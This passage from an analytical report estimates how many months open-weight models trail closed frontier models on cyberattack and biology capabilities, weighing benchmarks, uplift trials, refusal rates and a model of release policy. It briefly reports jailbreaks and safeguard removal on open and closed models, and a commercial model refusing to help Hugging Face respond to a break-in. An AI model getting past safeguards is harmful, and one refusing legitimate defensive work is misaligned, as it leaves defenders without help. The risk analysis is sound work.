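| About as many exploits in Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3, weights out in late August | 4.7 months |
| A score above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, a general measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights out on November 4 | 6.9 months |
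| 165 points on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | None by October 23; GLM-5.3 had 160 | More than 6.5 months |
| About 161 points on ECI, a general measure | None by September 1; Kimi K3 had 157.3 | More than 4.8 months |

The four-month lag gave the closest date for exploit building, about three weeks too early. The seven-month lag was right to within days for general ability on the Progress Index, though Fable 5 is probably slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. The ten-month date is still two months away and could prove right for the cybersecurity index or ECI, where no open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level in the latest published results.

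With hindsight, someone can find a standard that fits almost any lag, so the exercise is useful only if forecasters name the standard beforehand. Forecasters also can't tell from one case which lag to use for the next model, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in cyberattack ability and Z.ai responded with training aimed at that skill.

scaling01's forecasts, made in July, were later than most of these results. They concern the date when Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score, and they differ by the trend line used:

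| Trend extended | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | November 7, 2026 to February 22, 2027 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | October 24, 2026 to April 21, 2027 |
| All leading Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027 |

The forecasts may still be right about ECI, since none of their central dates has passed. But they would have misled anyone who used them to predict dangerous capabilities. Z.ai published a model that builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview does, eight weeks before the earliest date in the forecast interval for Mythos Preview and four months before the central date. The extrapolation isn't at fault, because it was about general capability. Predicting when criminals could download Mythos-level hacking ability required a forecast of hacking ability specifically.

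### Biology has no measured lag

No published biology test gives a lag in months and also names the closed model and the dates used to calculate it. The closest is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyberattack and biology tasks.

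The phrase is hard to turn into a date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 54 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5, it must have matched some older closed model, which the article doesn't name. The article also uses one phrase for two fields that may have different lags. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyberattack tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark on it, so that part of the comparison can't be based on a full score.

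The number is missing partly because of who runs the tests. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models respond to risky biology requests, notes that most leading companies now run their own biosecurity evaluations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that keeping such tests secret may stop hazardous information from spreading, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the tests' quality or compare their results. Closed developers therefore have scores for their own models that nobody else can use to measure the lag.

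Tests of open-weight models have the opposite problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a model called Beam with twelve open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It uses several biology tests, some of them on virology and molecular biology, and runs each model three times on every automated test. Measuring a lag requires a common set-up like this, but the comparison includes no closed models. Adding half a dozen closed models with known release dates, tested without their safeguards, would give the first proper estimate of the lag in biology.

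The report's grading would need to change first. On three of the tests, a jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grades the answers, and all three are also among the models compared. A language model may favour answers that resemble its own, which could raise the scores of some open-weight models and make a gap with closed ones look smaller. The tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, but they weight every question equally, so two models with the same score may know quite different things, only some of which matter for misuse.

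An older result from Shanghai AI Lab (2025) doesn't help with dates either. The lab sorted models into risk zones and could not rule out that most of them were in its yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. It added that firmer claims would need more detailed analysis of the threats. Two models with the same zone label may have entered that zone at very different times.

General science scores are at best weak evidence about the gap in dangerous capabilities. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI measured 74.5% for GLM-5.2 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's odds of a right answer were 1.7 times GLM-5.2's, compared with 5.6 times on the programming test PortBench. The gap in science may therefore be smaller than the gap in software. But laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill, which olympiad problems don't test.

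### Trials with people

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists three ways to evaluate misuse risk. Automated tests give the model questions and tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe it by hand. In an uplift trial, one group works with the model and a control group works without it. The difference in their results is the model's contribution, or uplift.

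Uplift trials come closest to measuring what matters, which is whether a model helps an untrained person do something they otherwise couldn't. A trial doesn't produce a lag by itself, because it measures the difference between two groups at one time with one model. To estimate the lag in months, researchers would have to test a group using an open-weight model alongside groups using several generations of closed models, then find the closed generation that gave the same uplift. Each additional model would require more participants.

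*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) cites work of this kind from 2023 onwards, including a 2025 study by Romero-Severson and colleagues of skills in a real biological laboratory. That study predates DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it can't date the gap for any of the models people now worry about. Slow trials will always have this problem as long as new models arrive every few weeks.

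In biology, even the starting date is uncertain. Nobody has announced an equivalent of Mythos Preview, a model that clearly reached a dangerous capability on a known date. The nearest public sign of such a capability is a developer's decision to add safeguards. *BioTIER* reports that Google DeepMind deployed precautionary measures with Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the company's alert threshold for CBRN risks but stayed below its critical level. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 after assessing that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training.

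Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, and Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026. Neither was necessarily the first closed model to get such protections. With lags of four to ten months, these two starting dates put the arrival of an open-weight equivalent anywhere from March 2026 to March 2027. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a risk has not shown that the risk is real, so an open-weight model that matches Opus 4.8 in biology might still give a novice little practical help.

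### Ability and refusal are different measurements

If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, a model's score can understate what it can do. A model that could answer a share p of the questions correctly but refuses a share r of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, scores (1 − r)p. A closed model that could answer 60% but refuses half therefore scores 30%, and seems to be behind an open-weight model that could answer 45% and never refuses.

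Refusal rates can differ widely between models. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use research has both peaceful and harmful applications). Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". The *Beam Model Technical Report* separates refusals from errors on its open-ended biology tests by having another model judge whether each answer is a refusal, regardless of whether it is correct.

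CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measures only how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives. CAISI describes the test as assessing "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed answer could still be wrong. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more detail. The American models were running with their public safeguards, so their low scores show that the safeguards worked, not how much biology the models know.

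Those results don't show that GLM-5.2 leads American models in dangerous biology, or even that it has caught up. They do matter for the danger a model poses on its release day, since a person with no technical skill will use it unmodified. Publicly known ways of getting past safeguards gave such a person little extra help, because they often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI tried only prompts, and it calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse because people with more skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models.

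Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards on many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developer of a closed model can fix such flaws. The capability lag describes what a determined person can get from downloaded weights, while the refusal rate describes what a casual user gets, so the single date given by D + L can't cover both.

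### From a download to an attack

Even a correct D + L gives only the day when people can download the model. Commey distinguishes that day from the time each kind of actor would need to find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model, and from the time needed to turn the weights into a working attack or defence.

Well-funded attackers can get around a restriction on a model by stealing the weights, training their own model on the original's outputs, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign rival's model. Small companies and volunteer software maintainers usually can't, so withholding a model could delay defenders more than attackers.

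Commey puts this into a simple model. Each group i finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so it waits 1/λᵢ years on average. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λᵢt).

That chance is also the share of the capability that an open release would add for the group. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A release after one year would add 39% of the capability for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, if the capability is equally useful to both. For opportunistic criminals with no source other than a public download, release adds nearly all of it. L in the sum is the wait for this last group.

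The same model shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose selected defenders get the model first, and the rate at which they finish putting protections in place is μ. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends after τ years is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. If the arrival of an equivalent open-weight model ends the head start, τ is the lag L. The table applies the formula with Commey's rate for attackers.

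| Lag until an equivalent open-weight model | Defenders need 4.8 months on average (Commey's baseline) | Defenders need 2.4 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 72% |
| 7 months | 63% | 81% |
| 10 months | 68% | 83% |

Halving the time defenders take to install fixes helps them more than stretching the lag from four months to ten, so their speed matters more to them than the dispute over which figure is right. If attackers find substitutes quickly, even a long head start helps little. In one of Commey's examples, slow defenders facing fast attackers have an 11% chance of using a one-year window in time.

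Commey acknowledges that the rates in these calculations are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Commey also treats the groups' waits as independent. The release of a strong open-weight model breaks that assumption because it gives attackers and defenders the same substitute on the same day. The attackers' rate already includes foreign releases, so the percentages in the table are probably a little low.

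Commey's comparison of release policies is just as sensitive. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, and permanent restriction in 18.3%. The share for permanent restriction fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. These shares are not probabilities and can't determine what a developer should do, but they show which quantities a review would need to measure, and the benchmark lag is only one of them.

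The delay between download and use can be long for a model as large as Kimi K3. Commey counts effective access from the day an actor has both the weights and whatever else they need to use them, such as computing power. Interconnects reported on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the lack of attributed attacks may only mean that attackers needed more time, or that investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety.

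Defenders also benefit from downloadable models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In Commey's terms, Delangue and Papadatos disagree about which side turns a model into a working tool faster, and a lag between benchmark scores doesn't measure that.

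### Which estimates bear on danger

The estimates below are in order of relevance to dangerous capabilities. An estimate is directly relevant if its tests measure a dangerous skill and its result includes a closed model with a date. It is weakly relevant if it measures general ability, or if the comparison is too vague to give a date.

| Estimate | Lag | Relevance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview | About 5 months, from April 7 to the release of the weights | Direct, for cyberattack | Tests whether the model can build exploits by itself |
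| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Direct, for cyberattack | Short attack tasks and simulated networks, with no defenders |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2's cyberattack score | 4 months | Direct, for cyberattack | Exploit tests and hacking puzzles, with safeguards outside the model switched off |
| Barry at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Direct, for cyberattack | Mostly exploit building, though some scores use few tests |
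| SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web | "A few months" | Weak | The only estimate that covers biology, but with no matching closed model |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | 8 months | Weak | Cyberattack is a fifth of the weight |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | Weak | Hard tests of general skill, none on cyberattack or biology |
| scaling01, forecast for Mythos Preview's level | 8.6 to 11 months | Weak | Forecasts a general score and missed the speed of progress in exploits |
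| Epoch AI, average on ECI | 4 months | Weak | General ability, with a generous rule for catching up |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 months | Weak | General ability, dated from the closed model just above |
| Epoch AI, furniture-assembly test | 7 months | None | Measures an unrelated skill |
| CAISI, biology questions to GLM-5.2 | No lag | None, for ability | Measures how often the model complies and in how much detail |
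| *Beam Model Technical Report*, biology tests | No lag | None, for the gap | Compares open models only with one another |
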